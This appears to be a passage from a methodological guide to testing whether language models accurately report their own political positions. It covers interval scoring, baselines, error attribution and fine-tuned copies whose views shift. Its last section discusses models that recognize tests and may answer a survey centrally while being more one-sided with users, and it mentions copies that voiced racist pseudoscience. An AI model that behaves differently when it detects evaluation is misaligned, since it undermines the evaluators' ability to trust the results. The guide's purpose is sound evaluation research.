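About 80% of a model's 80% intervals should contain the true value. For most models, the share will probably be lower. Qin and Andriushchenko asked 11 models for 90% intervals on 1,000 forecasting questions, and even the best model's intervals, those from Gemini 3.1 Pro, contained the true value only 79% of the time. They also tested 80% intervals with three models, and the share was below 80% for all three.

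Coverage alone is easy to game, since a model that always answers "0 to 100" has perfect coverage and tells the user nothing. The *interval score* also takes width into account. For an interval from l to u,

interval score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from the true position to the interval)

where α is the chance of a miss that the model allows for, 0.2 for an 80% interval. The distance is zero if the interval contains the true position. Lower scores are better. The table shows the scores when the true position is 80.

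| Interval | Width | Distance missed by | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70 | 20 | 10 | 20 + 10 × 10 = 120 |
| 0–100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 30–90 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| 60–78 | 18 | 2 | 18 + 10 × 2 = 38 |
| 75–85 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

A range of 50–70 scores worse than 0–100 if it misses the true value by enough, but a narrow range that just misses scores better than a wide one that contains the true value.

The factor 2/α means that a model gets its best expected score by reporting its uncertainty honestly. Raising the upper end of an 80% interval by one point always adds one point to the width penalty, and it removes ten points from the penalty for a miss whenever the true position lies above the interval. This improves the expected score only if the model assigns more than a 10% chance to the true position being above the interval. The same reasoning applies to the lower end, so the best interval leaves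 a 10% probability on each side.

Suppose a model can correctly report the split in country B but can't predict whether it usually answers "somewhat agree" or "somewhat disagree". Its true position could then be either 80 or 55. Its best interval is 55–80, which scores 25 in both cases. A single guess at the midpoint, 67.5, would be wrong in both.

A tester can also correct intervals that are too narrow. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) did this for several small models in *LLMs are Overconfident*. One was GPT-4o mini, whose intervals contained the true answer about 60% of the time whether it was asked for 90% or 99% intervals. The researchers set some questions aside and measured how far the true answer fell outside the model's interval on each, counting the distance as negative if the answer fell inside. With 99 such questions and 80% intervals, the correction is the 80th smallest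 distance. If that is 12 points, the tester widens every later interval by 12 points at each end. An interval of 50–70 then becomes 38–82, which contains 80 and scores 44.

This correction works on average if the later questions resemble the ones set aside. A correction based on questions about the United States may be too small for questions about Egypt. *Beyond Conformal Predictors* (2024) recommends relying on scores such as the interval score when the questions are not similar enough. Either way, the main result should use the model's original intervals, because the corrected ones partly reflect the tester's skill.

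With 360 placements, one for each question and country, a calibrated model's coverage would usually fall between about 76% and 84% by chance. The real uncertainty is larger because errors on the same question are correlated across countries. A model that misjudges its own view on abortion will misplace itself in all six. To estimate the uncertainty, the tester can repeatedly draw questions at random with replacement and recalculate the scores each time. Each question drawn should keep all six of its placements.

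### A perfect correlation with poor answers

Many studies of self-knowledge report a correlation between a model's self-reports and its behavior. Four invented questions show that a correlation isn't enough to establish that a self-placement is accurate.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True position | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
| Model's report | 60 | 65 | 70 | 75 |
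| Error | +40 | +25 | +10 | −5 |

The correlation is 1, because the reports rise steadily with the true positions. But the model puts itself on the wrong side of the middle on two of the four questions, and its average error is 20 points, the same as if it had answered 50 every time. Correlation still shows whether a model can identify the issues on which it stands furthest to one side. The tester should report it alongside the average error, the direction of the errors and the share of answers on the correct side. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar) does part of this by reporting average error and bias as well as correlation.

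### What a model has to beat

The easiest baseline is to always answer 50. When the test asks for an interval, the baseline can use the range that contained the middle 80% of the model's true positions on a separate set of practice questions. If a model can't beat this baseline, its self-placements give users no useful information about its position.

Beating this baseline doesn't show self-knowledge, because an accurate answer may describe chatbots in general. Three further baselines, adapted from Blandfort and Pawar's controls, test for this. The tester asks the model the same question about a typical AI assistant, asks other models to guess the tested model's position, and asks an outside model to guess it from a record of the tested model's answers to other survey questions. The last comparison is fair only if the tested model sees the same record. The average measured position of other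 models is also worth including, since a similar average was the best predictor in Blandfort and Pawar's study.

In *Probable but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) tested 14 models that return a probability for each point on a rating scale. Given a Lithuanian employee's profile, every model predicted that person's answers less accurately than a simple baseline, the overall answer frequencies of other employees.

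Their study also shows why a test needs a precision check. A second sample of 100 real people scored lower than the best models on resemblance to the full survey, so at that sample size the measure could not rank models against people. For self-placement, the tester can split a country's respondents into two random halves, calculate the model's positions from one half, and score them against those calculated from the other. If these positions score barely better than the baselines, the survey is too small.

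The tester should use the practice questions to choose prompts and use the final questions only once. Each result applies only to the model version tested. In five of the ten product lines that Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė examined, the newest release did worse than an earlier one by more than chance would explain.

### Finding the source of an error

A tester can separate a model's mistakes about its own answers from its mistakes about the population by supplying the correct information in the prompt. If the prompt includes the true survey table, the remaining error should come from mistakes about the model's own answers. If it instead includes the model's measured answers, the remaining error should come from mistakes about the population. If it includes both, the model only has to do the arithmetic.

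The next table applies this to two of the earlier examples from country B. Both models answer "somewhat agree", which puts them at the 80th percentile, but predict that they answer "somewhat disagree". People there actually split 40/30/20/10, while model 1 estimates 20/30/30/20 and model 2 estimates 60/30/7/3.

| Information supplied | Model 1 reports | Model 2 reports |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35 | 75 |
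| Survey table | 55 | 55 |
| Its own measured answers | 65 | 93.5 |
| Both | 80 | 80 |

If supplying either piece alone makes an answer worse, as it does for model 2, the tester knows that two errors were cancelling out.

For model 1, the size of each error depends on which piece of information the tester supplies first. Averaging the results from the two orders is a fair way to divide the total error. It attributes 17.5 points to the model's view of the population and 27.5 to its view of itself.

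The extra information might change what a model says about its own answer, for example by showing that few people strongly agree. In every condition, the tester should therefore also ask the model what it would answer and how it thinks the population splits. The layout of the supplied answers also matters. When Babu and colleagues listed a model's past choices with the chosen option always first, other models that read the list seemed to move further from that model's choices. Much of this effect disappeared when they randomized the order and replaced the questions in the list with more stable ones.

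### Changing a copy's opinions

The strongest check is to change the opinions of a copy of the model and see whether its self-placement changes with them. A model that only repeats a general description of chatbots would keep giving the old answer.

Such copies are easy to make. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on sets of 50 to 200 questions and answers in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*. One set gave right-leaning answers about economics. Another recommended country music and never mentioned parties or policies. Both moved the model's views to the right on unrelated subjects. The table gives results from Pew questions and a German voting-advice questionnaire. The first column is the model's alignment with Democrats minus its alignment with Republicans. The AfD is the party furthest to the right in the German parliament.

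| Version of GPT-4.1 | Closer to Democrats (+) or Republicans (−) | Agreement with the Greens | Agreement with the AfD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | +0.047 | 86% | 24% |
| Right-leaning economics | +0.008 | 75% | 34% |
| Left-leaning economics | +0.072 | 90% | 18% |
| Country music | −0.058 | 18% | 89% |
| Pop, indie and hip-hop | +0.076 | 90% | 18% |

All these copies scored within one percentage point of the original on a mathematics test, so a general loss of ability cannot explain the poor self-placements. Some copies also made extreme statements, including racist pseudoscience, so a tester should not release them. The effect was smaller in Gemma 3 12B.

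The tester measures each copy's opinions again, in both answer orders. On a separate set of two-option questions, the original GPT-4.1 changed its majority choice when the order was reversed on 18% of questions, and the copy trained on right-leaning economics did so on 40%. The right-leaning option originally always came first, which made that copy's shift look about 40% larger than it was.

Next, the tester asks the original and the copy to place themselves, and calculates

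tracking = Σ (change in true position × change in reported position) / Σ (change in true position)²

with the sums running over the questions. A value of 1 means that the reports move as far as the opinions do, and 0 means that they don't follow them. If a copy's true position falls by 25 points on one question and 10 on another, while its reports fall by 10 and 4, its tracking is 0.4. The shifts have to be fairly large, because noise in the measured positions pulls this figure towards 0.

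A model's reports should also stay the same on topics where its opinions did. On Pew's 2020 questions about guns, the two music copies differed by 0.46 in their closeness to the parties, but on questions about trust in science they differed by only 0.02. A copy that has merely learned to call itself conservative might report a similar shift on both topics. The tester would have to check the percentiles directly, because closeness to the parties can't reveal a change on questions where the two parties agree.

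The copy's self-placement could track its views after the new training even without self-knowledge. The training might change what the copy believes about the public, so the prompt should include the survey table. It might also change what the copy says about all AI systems, so the copy should answer the same question about typical assistants. The result might also be predictable from the training material, so another model should read that material and try to place the copy.

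Guessing would be harder for copies whose views had changed less predictably. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) trained one model to favour coastal teams and another to favour Southern teams. Each was expected to adopt its region's politics, but their answers changed on many political questions in no clear partisan direction. If such a model could correctly report how its views had changed, guessing from stereotypes would not explain its accuracy. However, these models were less coherent than the original and sometimes contradicted themselves, so their positions might be too unstable to locate.

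A negative result could depend on the model's size or on when in training it is tested. In Atkinson and colleagues' experiments, a model's choices changed well before its reports became accurate, so the tester should check copies saved at several points in training. Their Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters ended up with reports somewhat opposite to their choices.

Vaugrante and colleagues' results suggest that models may describe their own opinions with mixed accuracy. Their models' ratings of their own harmfulness matched their behaviour fairly well, but the match was weaker on a moral values questionnaire, which is closer to an opinion survey. Models trained on wrong trivia answers described their values on equality and purity as reversed, but their questionnaire answers had not reversed.

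Even a copy that passes might not be observing itself. Singh and colleagues point out that fine-tuning could store a fact about the model's preferences alongside the preferences, and the model could retrieve that fact. The stored fact could go out of date if later training changed the model's opinions.

### Models that recognize the test

A list of survey questions doesn't look much like an ordinary conversation, and leading models can often tell when someone is evaluating them. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) calls this the blind spot of any test based on behaviour. Recognizing a test doesn't necessarily change a model's answers, and the paper describes one experiment that found little effect when reasoning models said they were being tested. But it also cites a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment because the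 model appeared to recognize the evaluation.

The main danger in testing self-placement is that a model might give centrist answers to the survey and then correctly report that it is near the centre, even though it gives users more one-sided answers. Neither comparing the model with a typical assistant nor supplying the survey table would reveal this.

To check whether a model answers differently when it recognizes a test, the tester can put some of the questions into realistic conversations, for example with someone who is preparing for a dinner-table argument and asks for the model's view. If the answers differ from those in the survey format, the tester should score the self-placement against both. *EvalDetectBench*, by Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), measures how easily models recognize a given evaluation, and a tester could use it to check whether the rewritten questions are harder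 to recognize as a test.
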